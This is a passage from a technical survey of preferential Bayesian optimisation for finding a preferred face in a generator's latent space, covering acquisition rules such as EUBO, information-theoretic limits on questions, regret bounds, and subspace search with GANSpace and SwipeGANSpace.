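Going through the 38 materials in random order, with one new material per click, would take about 19 clicks on average to find the target. Choosing the most uncertain material was therefore hardly better than using no model. Brochu and colleagues suspect that this rule keeps picking extreme materials from the corners of the parameter space, which provide little information about the rest. An avatar search is harder because there are far more than 38 faces and the person has no target picture to compare them with.

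A weakness of the rule is that it treats μ⁺ as a known number. This is often reasonable in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, because a reading gives a precise value for a code. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) points out that with comparisons, the uncertainty stays high even at codes the person has already judged. The score for C would be the same if A's standard deviation were 0.9 instead of 0.2, even though A's lead would be much less certain.

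### Looking for the image that beats most others

González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, start from the probability of winning. They fit a Gaussian process to pairs of codes and use it to predict π(v, u), the probability that v beats u. Each image then gets a score, its average chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the whole space:

C(v) = average of π(v, u) over all u.

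This is called the soft Copeland score, and the image with the highest score is called the Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory for a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. If the person's choices follow a single preference function f, an image with a higher value of f is more likely to be chosen over any given opponent, so the Condorcet winner is w*.

Their preferred rule, dueling Thompson sampling, picks a pair in two steps:

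1. Draw one function at random from the model, which amounts to one version of the win probabilities that fits the answers so far. Show the image with the highest soft Copeland score in that version.
2. Pair it with the image for which the model is least certain of the win probability.

The random draw provides exploration. Early draws differ a lot, so the first image of a pair can come from almost anywhere in the latent space. As the person makes more choices, the draws increasingly place the best images in the same area.

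In the second step, González and colleagues use the model's uncertainty about the probability that one face will beat another, which shrinks as the person gives more answers. The model gives A a 58% chance of beating B, so the outcome of that comparison is very uncertain. If the two faces are about equally good, it will stay uncertain however often the person compares them. A program that chose pairs with uncertain outcomes could therefore keep showing A and B forever.

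González and colleagues tested dueling Thompson sampling on four standard functions of one or two dimensions, with 200 comparisons per run and 20 runs. It was consistently the best rule. An expected-improvement rule in the style of Brochu and colleagues did poorly, which González and colleagues attributed to greedy choices and a badly calibrated model.

Scoring each image by its average chance of beating all possible opponents seems unlikely to work in a large latent space. A pair of StyleGAN codes has 1,024 numbers, and *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes that average as intractable even for problems of moderate dimension. The score also barely distinguishes between two very good faces, because both would beat a typical opponent almost every time.

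### Expected utility of the best option

If the program had to stop after the next answer and return the face with the highest estimated value, the best pair to show would be the one that raises the expected value of that face the most. This criterion is called the knowledge gradient. It is awkward to compute directly because, for each possible answer to every candidate pair, the program has to update its estimates and search the whole latent space for the best face.

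Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, found a shortcut. They score a pair by the expected value of whichever image is better, the expected utility of the best option (EUBO):

EUBO(v, u) = E[max(f(v), f(u))] = μᵤ + ΔΦ(Δ/s) + sφ(Δ/s).

Here μᵥ and μᵤ are the estimated values of the two images, Δ is μᵥ − μᵤ, and s is the standard deviation of f(v) − f(u). A pair scores well if at least one image has a high estimated value and the other has a real chance of being even better.

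They prove that if the person makes no mistakes, a pair with the highest EUBO is also the best last question. After the person chooses between v and u, the program can always hand over the winner, whose value is max(f(v), f(u)), so the face it hands over is worth at least EUBO(v, u) on average. Now take any question, and let v* and u* be the faces the program would hand over after each of the two answers. Whichever face it hands over is worth no more than the better of the two, so the average is at most EUBO(v*, u*). That is no higher than the highest EUBO of any pair, so no question can do better than the pair with the highest EUBO.

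The result is weaker when the person can choose wrongly. Lin and colleagues show that under Thurstone's model, the pair with the highest EUBO then falls short of the best error-free question by at most 0.43σ. In the example, this bound guarantees almost no gain, because the best error-free question would raise the expected value of the final face by 0.14 and the bound allows noise to reduce that by 0.13. The actual loss is much smaller. With the noise included, Wu and Gardner's formula for updated averages gives a gain of 0.11.

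If A has to be one of the two images, EUBO is equivalent to expected improvement over A, accounting for the uncertainty about A. The two approaches can pick different pairs when the program chooses both images. Astudillo and colleagues compared EUBO with a two-image version of expected improvement, which maximises the average amount by which the better image exceeds μ⁺, counting zero if neither does. In the example, this rule picks C and D, which score 0.21, against 0.20 for A and C. It leaves out A because A is unlikely to be much better than its own estimate.

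In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, measuring A again would be of little use, but with comparisons, showing A again lets the person judge whether C is an improvement. Astudillo and colleagues prove that in some cases the two-image rule never closes the gap to the best image, however many questions the person answers. With EUBO, the expected gap after n questions shrinks faster than 1/n, given a finite set of images and some further conditions. They also simulated a seven-dimensional search that began with a good solution whose value was well known, and found that expected improvement stalled while EUBO kept finding better solutions.

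### Information gain

A program can also ask whichever question teaches it most about f. Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The expected information from a comparison is

IG(v, u) = H(p) − E[H(p_f)],

where p is the model's prediction that v wins, and p_f is the probability that v would win if f were known. H(p) is large when the model can't predict the answer. The average of H(p_f) is large when the person would be unsure too, so subtracting it removes the pairs on which they would only be guessing.

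The table gives both scores for every pair of the four faces.

| Pair | Chance that the first face wins | EUBO | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 58% | 1.07 | 0.16 |
| A and C | 72% | 1.14 | 0.49 |
| A and D | 82% | 1.09 | 0.42 |
| B and C | 69% | 1.07 | 0.51 |
| B and D | 79% | 1.01 | 0.45 |
| C and D | 61% | 0.76 | 0.66 |

EUBO picks A and C. Information gain picks C and D, the pair with the lowest EUBO. The values of C and D are so uncertain that they probably differ by a lot, and the person would notice this difference but the model can't predict it. A and B have the least predictable answer in the table but give the least information, because the person would often be guessing.

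Comparing C with D is of little immediate use for finding the best face, because A stays ahead at 1.0 whichever one wins. A win would raise C's estimated value from 0.4 to 0.76, or D's from 0 to 0.70. If the program shows C with A instead and C wins, C's estimate rises to 1.36 and C becomes the new favourite. Comparing C with D might still help several questions later, but EUBO doesn't include that benefit because it measures only the value of the next answer.

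Lin and colleagues compared EUBO and information gain in simulations where 10% of the answers were wrong. EUBO did at least as well on every test problem, but information gain was only slightly behind when both criteria searched the same set of plausible options.

*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) gives a theoretical argument on the other side. It proves that, when a person's preferences are a weighted sum of an option's features, picking the most informative question each time is also the best way to reduce uncertainty over a whole series of questions. But the proof assumes that the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how close the two options are. Under that assumption, E[H(p_f)] is the same for every pair, so the most informative pair is the one whose answer is least predictable. That would be A and B, which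 is the worst choice under Thurstone's model. With faces, near-ties surely produce more mistakes, so the result doesn't apply.

*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) narrows the criterion to information about the highest value of f, so learning about mediocre faces counts for little. In the paper's simulations, EUBO found better solutions than this rule when every answer was definite. The new rule did better when people could say that they saw no difference and did so in roughly a tenth of comparisons.

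### What to compare the new image with

The rules also differ in which image serves as the reference. Brochu and colleagues keep showing the image with the highest estimated value. Others, including *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, keep the winner of the last comparison. If the person accidentally clicks on D instead of A, a program that keeps the last winner continues from D. A program that uses estimated values may also switch to D at first, but it will return to A once later answers bring D's estimate below A's.

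Erarslan and colleagues compare each new candidate with the previous one, whether or not it won. They developed this for products that spoil, and tried it on a machine that makes meat substitutes, whose samples the operators had to judge while still warm. Pictures don't spoil, but the experiments are useful because they put a price on restricting the reference. Using EUBO throughout, Erarslan and colleagues compared three designs:

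- two new candidates in every comparison
- one new candidate against the previous one
- one new candidate against each of the previous five

When only the person's answers took much effort, showing two new candidates worked best, though requiring one of the pair to be the previous candidate was only slightly worse. When producing a candidate took about as much effort as judging it, comparing each new candidate with the previous one worked best. When production took far more effort, it was worth collecting five answers for each new candidate. An image generator usually fits the first case, since making another face takes much less effort than judging one, and then there is no reason to include an old face in every pair.

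However, choosing both images freely can produce pairs that are hard to tell apart. Wu and Gardner plotted the pairs that EUBO chose on a two-dimensional test function and found that, late in the search, both points tended to collapse onto the estimated maximum. Someone choosing an avatar would then be looking at two nearly identical faces. The formula assumes that the person can always tell which image is better, so it doesn't penalize pairs for being too similar.

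Wu and Gardner derived the exact knowledge gradient from their formula for updated averages, and it accounts for mistaken choices. In a test with a simulated person who made no mistakes, it placed the two images on either side of the estimated maximum, where the person's choice indicates which way f slopes. EUBO finished slightly closer to the true maximum, with an error of 0.0182 against 0.0191 for the knowledge gradient. The wider spacing would probably be more useful with a real person, who sometimes chooses wrongly.

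### Rules trained in advance

On test problems with four to seven dimensions, Astudillo and colleagues found that EUBO took an average of 7 to 12 seconds to compute each pair. Lin and colleagues report that data scientists in pilot studies at Meta took an average of 8 to 13 seconds to answer a comparison, so a person could spend about as long waiting as choosing. To reduce the wait, Astudillo and colleagues suggest computing the next pair for both possible answers while the person is still looking at the current one.

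*PABBO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) moves the computation to before the session by training a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on many simulated searches. The network takes the comparisons so far as input and scores every candidate pair. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that its choices lead to high values of f, which are known during training because the program generates the functions itself. The network is also trained to predict the outcomes of comparisons, which helps it learn the shape of f from answers alone.

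Because the reward covers the whole search, the network can learn to select pairs that only become useful later. It also receives the number of comparisons made so far and the total allowed, so it can explore early and choose more cautiously near the end. EUBO doesn't account for later comparisons or how many remain. Zhang and colleagues report that their method is several orders of magnitude faster than the usual ones and often finds better solutions.

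The method depends on the training functions resembling people's real preferences, and a single person's answers could hardly reveal a mismatch. It also picks its pairs from a list of codes spread over the search space, and that list has to grow with the number of dimensions. In a space of 512 dimensions, any list of practical length would leave almost all of the space uncovered.

### Which rule does best

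EUBO is now the usual starting point. Astudillo and colleagues tested it on six problems, three of them built from real-world data, such as people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi. With 150 comparisons after a random start, EUBO did better on five of the six problems than Thompson sampling, two forms of expected improvement and a rule based on information about the maximum. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* also ranks it above Thompson sampling. *LILO* (2025), in which a language model turns written feedback into comparisons, also relies on EUBO.

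The exact knowledge gradient may be better still. Wu and Gardner compared it with EUBO and other methods on six functions of two to seven dimensions. When answers were only slightly noisy, the exact knowledge gradient performed best on all but one function. It also outperformed nearly all the other methods when the simulated person was much less reliable, making mistakes in 30% of comparisons among the best 1% of options. It looks like the more sensible choice for an avatar search in a small space, since it is designed for a person who makes mistakes.

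Surprisingly, an ordinary two-image form of expected improvement, with no adjustment for comparisons, was competitive with both. This may be consistent with the stalling that Astudillo and colleagues found, because their two rules performed similarly early on and expected improvement stalled only once the value of the best option was well known. A search with fifty questions may end before the stalling matters.

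The ranking changes in larger spaces. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* tested rules in up to 102 dimensions, including local ones that look for new candidates only near the current best. The most robust one searches a box around the current best. The box grows after new candidates win several times in a row and shrinks after several losses. The paper uses two rules for picking candidates inside the box, one of which is EUBO. The local rules did better than using EUBO over the whole space when f had many dimensions and changed quickly. Their advantage was smaller on very smooth functions, and a bad starting point could trap them.

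Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated answers. The paper's standard tests also allowed ten comparisons per dimension, which would mean 5,120 questions for a 512-dimensional StyleGAN code.

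## How many comparisons a search needs

The person can only answer "left" or "right", so each answer carries at most one bit of information, however well the program chooses its pairs. There are 2ᵀ possible sequences of T answers. If the program always returns the same final image for the same answers, it can return at most 2ᵀ different images after T questions. It therefore needs at least log₂ N questions to be able to return any of N images.

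### Counting the answers

Suppose each number in the latent code can take 8 levels. With 16 numbers there are 8¹⁶ = 2⁴⁸ codes, so finding the best one takes at least 48 answers, even if the person never makes a mistake. For StyleGAN's 512 numbers, the minimum is 3 × 512 = 1,536.

A search reaches this minimum only if every answer rules out half of the remaining codes. That is possible if the person's liking has a single peak along each number and the position of that peak doesn't depend on the other numbers. Comparing levels 4 and 5 then shows which half of the range holds the peak, and two more questions find the exact level. But if the person's liking for one image were unrelated to their liking for any other, each answer would rule out only the losing image, and the search would take 2⁴⁸ − 1 comparisons. A search needs fewer comparisons when liking changes smoothly from code to code, because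 each answer then gives information about many images the person hasn't seen.

The count also assumes that any code could be the best and that the search must find the best one. The second assumption is stricter than necessary, because smoothness makes the neighbours of the best code nearly as good. If one code in a thousand would satisfy the person, the search needs only about 10 ideal questions, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. But good codes are much rarer than that in a large space. For StyleGAN, accepting either of two neighbouring levels for every number only lowers the minimum from 1,536 questions to 1,024. A good prior relaxes the first assumption. If earlier users' choices show which half of the range holds the best level of each number, the program needs one fewer question per number, and the minimum for 16 numbers falls from 48 to 32.

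Mistakes further increase the number of comparisons needed. An answer that is right with probability p carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the entropy from the previous section.

| Chance that an answer is right | Bits per answer | Minimum for 16 numbers | Minimum for 512 numbers | What 50 answers can single out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 48 | 1,536 | one code in 10¹⁵ |
| 90% | 0.53 | about 90 | about 2,900 | one in 100 million |
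| 75% | 0.19 | about 254 | about 8,100 | one in 700 |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 1,650 | about 53,000 | one in 3 |

Even these figures are optimistic. An obvious way to correct mistakes is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. At 75% accuracy, asking each of the 48 questions 31 times gets all of them right about 94% of the time, but takes 1,488 answers instead of 254. The table also assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every question. Under the choice models, mistakes become more common as the search approaches the best image. If the person chooses correctly only 58% of the time, each choice provides less than 0.02 bits of information.

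The avatar experiments limited each participant to fifty questions. Fifty perfect answers could just about identify the best of 8 levels for each of 16 numbers, and fifty answers at 75% accuracy could do so for three. No acquisition function can raise these limits, so a program has to search fewer dimensions, get more information from each answer, or start with a better prior.

### Regret

Counting gives a minimum for any program but doesn't tell us how close a particular program comes to it. Theorists usually study that through regret, the accumulated shortfall of the images shown. If the program shows images v and u in question t, the regret after T questions is

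R(T) = Σ [f(w*) − ½(f(vₜ) + f(uₜ))],

summed over t = 1 to T. A pair made up of the best image and one that is worse by 0.6 adds 0.3. If the average R(T)/T shrinks towards 0, the images shown become, on average, as good as the best one.

Kayal and colleagues, and Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024) in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, instead measure an image's shortfall as P(w* beats it) − ½, which is 0 for the best image and close to ½ for a very poor one. Both papers call this measure equivalent to the difference in f, up to constants. If f runs from −5 to 5, switching measures changes the regret by a factor of between 4 and 20. The logistic curve gets flatter as the difference in f grows, so the ratio of the probability measure to that difference falls from ¼ for very small differences to 1/20 at the largest, where a difference of 10 gives a probability measure of about 0.5. *Conservative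 Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves the equivalence using the curve's steepest and flattest slopes, ¼ and about 1/22,000 over this range, which gives a much looser bound on the constant.

Regret is a harsh measure for an avatar search, where the only harm from a bad face along the way is the time spent rejecting it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, simulated searches in which EUBO ended with a slightly better image than their own method but built up more than 2.5 times the regret. Most people would prefer EUBO's result. Still, a bound on regret also limits how bad the final image can be, because at least one of the images shown must be no worse than the average. The program can't tell directly which one, since it receives only choices, not values. Xu and colleagues return the new image from the comparison where their model's uncertainty was lowest,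 and they prove that this image's shortfall shrinks as T grows.

### How much there is to learn

All the bounds depend on how complicated f might be. The usual measure is the maximum information gain,

Γ(T) = max ½ ln det(**I** + **K**/λ).

Here **K** contains the pair kernel's value for every two of the T comparisons, λ is a constant that acts like a noise variance, and the maximum runs over all choices of T pairs. This maximum is the most information about f that the program could gain from T noisy readings of the gaps between images.

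If a search makes 50 comparisons with λ = 1 and the two images in each pair are unrelated, each pair has a kernel value of 2 with itself. When the 50 pairs are also unrelated to each other, the formula gives 25 ln 3 ≈ 27.5. When they are all the same pair, it gives only ½ ln 101 ≈ 2.3, because each repetition adds less than the one before. In a small, smooth space, the program soon runs out of unrelated pairs and Γ(T) levels off. A 512-dimensional space probably has room for 50 unrelated pairs, in which case Γ(50) is as large as it can be.

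How fast Γ(T) grows depends on the kernel. If f is a weighted sum of d features, Γ(T) grows like d ln T. For the kernel used so far, it grows like (ln T)ᵈ⁺¹. For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions and have a smoothness setting ν, it grows like T to the power d/(2ν + d).

### Three bounds on the regret

Xu and colleagues proved the first bound of this kind for preferential Bayesian optimisation. Their program pairs the newest image from the previous question with a challenger. It chooses the image that could beat the newest one by the largest margin under any scoring function that fits the person's answers almost as well as the best-fitting function.

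Pásztor and colleagues choose the pair through a game between a leader and a follower. For every possible first image, the follower finds the opponent against which that image has the lowest plausible chance of winning. The leader then picks the first image for which this chance is highest. This pairs a strong candidate with its toughest opponent.

Kayal and colleagues divide the questions into rounds and eliminate candidates at the end of each round. The table gives their comparison of the three bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. Γ is held fixed in the last column.

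| Source | Total regret | Average per question | Questions needed to halve the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | (ΓT)^¾ | Γ^¾ / T^¼ | 16 times as many |
| Pásztor and colleagues | κ²Γ√T | κ²Γ / √T | 4 times as many |
| Kayal and colleagues | √(ΓT) | √(Γ/T) | 4 times as many |

Γ isn't fixed, though, and for rougher functions it can grow so fast that a bound becomes useless. With a Matérn kernel and ν = 2.5, the bound from Pásztor and colleagues guarantees progress only in fewer than five dimensions. The bound from Xu and colleagues requires ν above 6 even in two dimensions. The bound from Kayal and colleagues guarantees eventual progress in any number of dimensions.

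### The curvature constant

The constant κ in the table is the inverse of the logistic curve's smallest slope, which makes it about 22,028 if f ranges over [−5, 5]. An analysis that treats every comparison as if it could be as uninformative as one between the best and the worst image ends up multiplying the regret by some power of κ. In the bound from Pásztor and colleagues, κ² comes to about 485 million. (Xu and colleagues don't state how their bound depends on κ.)

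Most comparisons in a sensible search aren't like that. Between two equally good images, the inverse slope is only 4. Kayal and colleagues designed their rounds so that the program soon compares only images of similar value:

1. The first round takes about √T questions, and later rounds are longer. For T = 50 the rounds have 8, 20 and 22 questions.
2. Within a round, the program always shows the remaining pair whose outcome its model is most uncertain about. This uncertainty depends only on which pairs the person has already compared, so the answers don't affect the choice of pairs until the round ends.
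3. At the end of the round, the program fits its model to that round's answers. It drops any image that would lose to some other remaining image more often than not, even on the most favourable plausible estimate.

If the first round is long enough, each surviving image has between a 25% and a 75% chance of beating any other. The inverse slope is then at most 1/(¼ × ¾) ≈ 5.3, so the proof can use 6 instead of 22,028 for all later rounds. Choosing pairs without looking at the answers also allows narrower confidence intervals, which improves the bound by a factor of √Γ. In a short session, however, working in rounds leaves many answers out of the last fit. With fifty questions, that fit would use only 22 answers, although the earlier eliminations would still help.

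Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, get a similar result without rounds. Their program picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated values plus a bonus for uncertainty about the gap. The main term of their bound doesn't contain κ, but a second term does. If f is a weighted sum of d features, this second term is κd³, up to constants and logarithms. Theorists call it lower-order because it grows with T only through logarithms. With 16 features and κ = 22,028, it is about 90 million, but the regret from fifty questions can't exceed 500 on that scale, so the bound guarantees nothing for a session of that length.

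### Whether comparisons cost more than scores

Xu and colleagues expect a search to need more comparisons than numerical scores, on the common argument that scores hold more information. Their bound is worse than the classic one for scores by a factor of about T^¼, which they call reasonable. Kayal and colleagues show that this extra factor came from the method of proof. Their own bound has the same form as the best ones for scores, so the number of questions needed grows at the same rate with either kind of feedback. Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, prove a similar match for Thompson sampling.

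A one-bit choice can be as useful as a rating with several digits if the person's judgement is noisy, because most of those digits are then noise. Suppose that the values of unrelated images have a standard deviation of 1, and that the person perceives each value with normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. They can either report the value they perceive for one image or choose between two images. The table shows how much information each answer gives about f.

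| Noise σ | Bits from a score | Bits from a comparison | Comparisons worth one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 0.90 | 3.7 |

Comparisons can therefore take two to four times as many questions as scores, even when both need the same order of samples. That matters a lot if a person will only answer fifty. The table also assumes that people's scores are no noisier than their comparisons, which is doubtful given the drifting scales described earlier.

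The claim that no method could do substantially better with comparisons is less secure than the bound. Kayal and colleagues reason that two noisy readings are enough to produce one comparison, so T comparisons can't give more information than 2T readings. A known result gives the minimum number of readings any method needs, and a method that uses comparisons should need at least half that many. But that result assumes normal noise, while the logistic model corresponds to Gumbel noise, so they describe the argument as an informal justification, not a proof.

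The guarantee also applies only when T is at least a threshold T₀, which depends on κ because the first round has to be long enough to remove the poor candidates. The formula gives very large thresholds, above 10¹⁶ for 275 candidates with values from −3 to 3, λ = 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure. The method may well work much sooner, since the constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

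All three bounds assume that the program knows the right kernel and that the person's answers follow a logistic model with an unchanging f. But a fifty-question session gives little information about the kernel, and the person's preferences can change during it. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* also objects that the method from Xu and colleagues chooses its settings using direct measurements of f, which a search based only on comparisons doesn't have.

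The method matches the growth rate for scores, but searches with scores also need very many questions in high dimensions. To return an image that the best one would beat at most ½ + ε of the time, the method needs on the order of 1/ε^(2 + d/ν) questions with a Matérn kernel. For ν = 2.5, halving ε multiplies the number of questions by about 7 in two dimensions and about 340 in sixteen. For the kernel used in the earlier sections, Kayal and colleagues give the simpler rate 1/ε², but this rate omits a power of ln T whose exponent rises with the dimension. At T = 50 and d = 16, the omitted factor is more than ten billion.

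### What the simulations found

The experiments published with these bounds used simulated answers, mostly over far more than fifty questions. Kayal and colleagues compared their method with Pásztor and colleagues' method on one-dimensional functions, using 300 questions for smooth random curves and 2,000 for the Ackley function, which has many small peaks. Over 60 runs, Kayal and colleagues' method had lower average regret on every function. Its regret stayed roughly level within each round and dropped sharply when the program eliminated candidates.

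Their most realistic test used Yelp reviews of 275 restaurants in Philadelphia. It included 20 users who had each reviewed at least 90 of the restaurants. A language model turned each restaurant's reviews into a vector of 32 numbers, which served as the restaurant's code, and a user's star ratings served as f. The 5,500 combinations of user and restaurant had only 2,563 reviews, so the experimenters estimated more than half of the ratings from those of similar users. A program then generated the comparisons from the logistic model.

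The elimination method again had lower regret than the method it was compared with over 2,000 questions, but that is a very large number for choosing among 275 restaurants. In principle, about 8 error-free bits would be enough, and even a simple knockout in which the winner stays on would take only 274 error-free comparisons. With T = 2,000, the first round alone has 45 questions, so a user who stopped after 50 would have seen almost nothing but exploration. The experimenters also tuned the width of each method's confidence intervals on this dataset, which a program can't do with a new person who answers only once.

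Pásztor and colleagues had used the same data to compare their method with five other rules for choosing pairs, giving every rule the same confidence intervals. After 2,000 questions, their method had the lowest regret on the Yelp data, 175 against 199 for the next best. Averaged over the run, a regret of 175 means that the best restaurant would have beaten a typical suggestion about 59% of the time. Their method had the lowest regret on four of the eight problems, including Yelp.

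The runner-up on Yelp chose pairs the same way as Xu and colleagues' method. It beat the leader–follower game on the other four problems despite having a much worse published bound, so a better bound doesn't guarantee a better search at this length. On the Ackley function, every rule's regret grew at an almost constant rate at first. Pásztor and colleagues take this to suggest that some exploration is unavoidable.

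Xu and colleagues tested numbers of comparisons closer to what a person would accept. After 30 comparisons, their method found the best average solution on six of seven standard two-dimensional functions. Its remaining shortfall ranged from 0.008 standard deviations of f on the easiest function to 1.83 on the hardest, so 30 answers aren't always enough even in two dimensions. Over 100 comparisons on random twelve-dimensional functions, the reported solution kept improving, and faster than with a rival method, but the functions came from a Gaussian process with the kind of kernel that the method assumes.

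### What each question costs

The number of questions matters because each one takes time for the person to choose, the program to compute the next pair, and the generator to produce the images. The data scientists in Meta's pilot studies took 8 to 13 seconds per choice, so fifty choices would take 7 to 11 minutes.

A person can easily spend longer waiting for images than choosing between them. In twelve dimensions, the program from Xu and colleagues took an average of 18 seconds per step on a personal computer. They consider this small because a query can be very slow in other applications, such as heating a room to a new temperature and asking the occupants whether it is more comfortable. In an avatar search, however, most choices take less than 18 seconds. If the generator also needs 5 seconds for each of two images and the person takes 10 seconds to choose, one question takes 38 seconds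 and fifty take about half an hour. Reusing an earlier image in each pair would save 5 seconds per question.

Fatigue makes later answers less informative. Suppose someone is right 90% of the time for the first 25 questions and 75% of the time for the next 25. Their 50 answers carry at most 18 bits, compared with 27 if their accuracy had stayed at 90%. If it then drops to 60%, another 50 questions add at most 1.5 bits. All three bounds assume that the choice model stays the same throughout, so they don't account for fatigue.

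A program can therefore get much more information per minute just by removing the wait between pairs. At 75% accuracy, a person who answers every 38 seconds provides about 0.3 bits a minute. If the next pair is ready as soon as they choose, they answer every 10 seconds and provide about 1.1 bits a minute. Preparing the next pair for both possible answers, as suggested earlier, would shorten the wait, but the program would have to generate twice as many images.

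## Searching fewer dimensions

Shorter waits let a person answer more questions, but not the 1,536 or more needed to search all 512 numbers of a StyleGAN code. The program can instead search only a subspace, a lower-dimensional part of the latent space where perhaps 4 or 16 numbers are enough to describe each code.

### Why fifty answers are too few in 512 dimensions

A Gaussian process can predict the value of a new image only if that image resembles some of the judged images more than others, but in 512 dimensions it resembles them all almost equally.

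Suppose the program draws codes whose 512 entries are independent standard normal numbers. The squared distance between two such codes averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of only 64. With κ = 1, a typical kernel value is exp(−512), which is so close to zero that the person's answers don't affect the predictions for new images. The program can lower κ until a typical kernel value is 0.5, but then nearly every pair of codes has a value close to 0.5. The second column of the table gives the range of kernel values that covers 90% of pairs.

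| Dimensions | Kernel values for 90% of pairs | Alignment with the preferred direction after 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 to 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.32 to 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 512 | 0.47 to 0.54 | 0.24 |

After fifty comparisons between random 512-number codes, with σ = 1, the estimated values of new random images have a standard deviation of only about 0.07. The model's uncertainty about each value is still close to 1, so the program has almost no basis for choosing among them.

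The last column assumes a much simpler preference, where f rises steadily in one direction and depends on nothing else. The program can then estimate that direction by averaging the steps from loser to winner. In 512 dimensions, fifty error-free answers give an alignment of 0.24, where 1 is perfect, so most of a step in the estimated direction changes the face in ways that don't matter to the person.

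*Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* calls high-dimensional search infeasible for existing methods that use pairwise comparisons. The local search rules in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* address the same difficulty. *High-Dimensional Dueling Optimization with Preference Embedding* notes that modelling pairs doubles the number of dimensions. Some methods avoid the doubling by keeping one image of the pair fixed, but that may make them less effective.

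StyleGAN's w codes are easier to search than this calculation suggests, because their entries aren't independent. The codes vary much more in some directions than in others, and a program can find those directions before the session starts.

### Principal components of latent codes

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. For StyleGAN it takes three steps:

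1. Draw many random vectors z and run them through the mapping network to get a large sample of w codes.
2. Subtract the average code w̄ and find the direction p₁ along which the codes vary most. Then find p₂, the direction of greatest variation at right angles to p₁, and so on.
3. Keep the top d′ directions and discard the rest.

A face in the subspace then needs only d′ numbers, a₁ to a_d′, and its full code is

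w = w̄ + a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a_d′p_d′.

The synthesis network s turns this code into a picture as usual. The principal component analysis has to use w instead of z, because z varies equally in every direction, so no component captures more of the variation than any other.

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that the principal components of StyleGAN's latent codes give important and often interpretable controls over its images. Finding them requires no labelled pictures. But the method ranks directions by how much the codes vary along them, not by how much a person cares about the resulting changes. If glasses depend mainly on the fortieth component, a search over the top 16 has little control over them.

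### How SwipeGANSpace picks the next face

Nakashima and colleagues built SwipeGANSpace on these components. It shows one face at a time, like a dating app. The person swipes right if they prefer the new face to the previous one, and left if they prefer the previous one.

Nakashima and colleagues wanted a subspace large enough for varied faces, but Bayesian optimisation becomes less effective as dimensions are added. They therefore gave each component its own model, which only has to learn how the person's preference depends on one number. Each model uses Chu and Ghahramani's method with a software library's default settings.

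The program also has to decide which component to vary next. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best-paying slot machine while playing. Each component gets the score

U_i = r_i + √(α ln t / N_i),

where t is the number of the current question, N_i is how often the program has varied component i, and r_i is the share of those times that the new image won. Nakashima and colleagues set α to 0.5. The square root is a bonus for components that the program has rarely varied.

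For example, the scores at question 20 might be as follows.

| Component | Times varied | Wins for the new image | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.37 |

Component 4 has the highest score, mostly because the program has varied it only twice. The program then makes the next image:

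1. An acquisition function uses component 4's model to choose a new value for a₄.
2. Each of the other components takes its best value so far, according to its own model.
3. The program converts the four numbers into a full code w and generates the face.

Component 4 gets a reward of 1 if the person prefers the new face to the previous one, and 0 otherwise. If the reward is 0, component 4's score drops to 1.05, and the program next varies component 1, which has a score of 1.06.

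With fifty questions, the program can vary each of 4 components about 12 times, but each of 16 only about 3 times. Three error-free answers are just enough to find the best of 8 levels of a component, if the components don't affect each other.

### What the separate models miss

Optimising each component separately finds the best face if f is a sum of functions, one for each component. But how much a person likes glasses may depend on the age of the face. Suppose f has the following values.

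| | No glasses | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Younger face | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Older face | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If the search starts from the younger face without glasses, changing either feature alone makes the face worse, so the program would keep both as they are and might never show the older face with glasses. One participant in the user study described a similar problem, saying that the first image they selected almost determined the later ones.

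The reward causes a different problem because it depends on the previous image. Suppose the best face so far has a value of 1.0. The program tries a much older version, which has a value of 0.2 and loses. It then restores the age but tries heavier glasses, which gives a value of 0.7. This image beats the previous one, so the glasses component gets a reward, even though the heavier glasses made the best face worse. If the glasses model counts this as a win for heavier glasses over the old ones, its estimates will move in the wrong direction.

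A single model of whole faces wouldn't make this mistake, because its input would also include the change in age. That may be why Erarslan and colleagues, who modelled whole candidates, lost little by always comparing a new candidate with the previous one.

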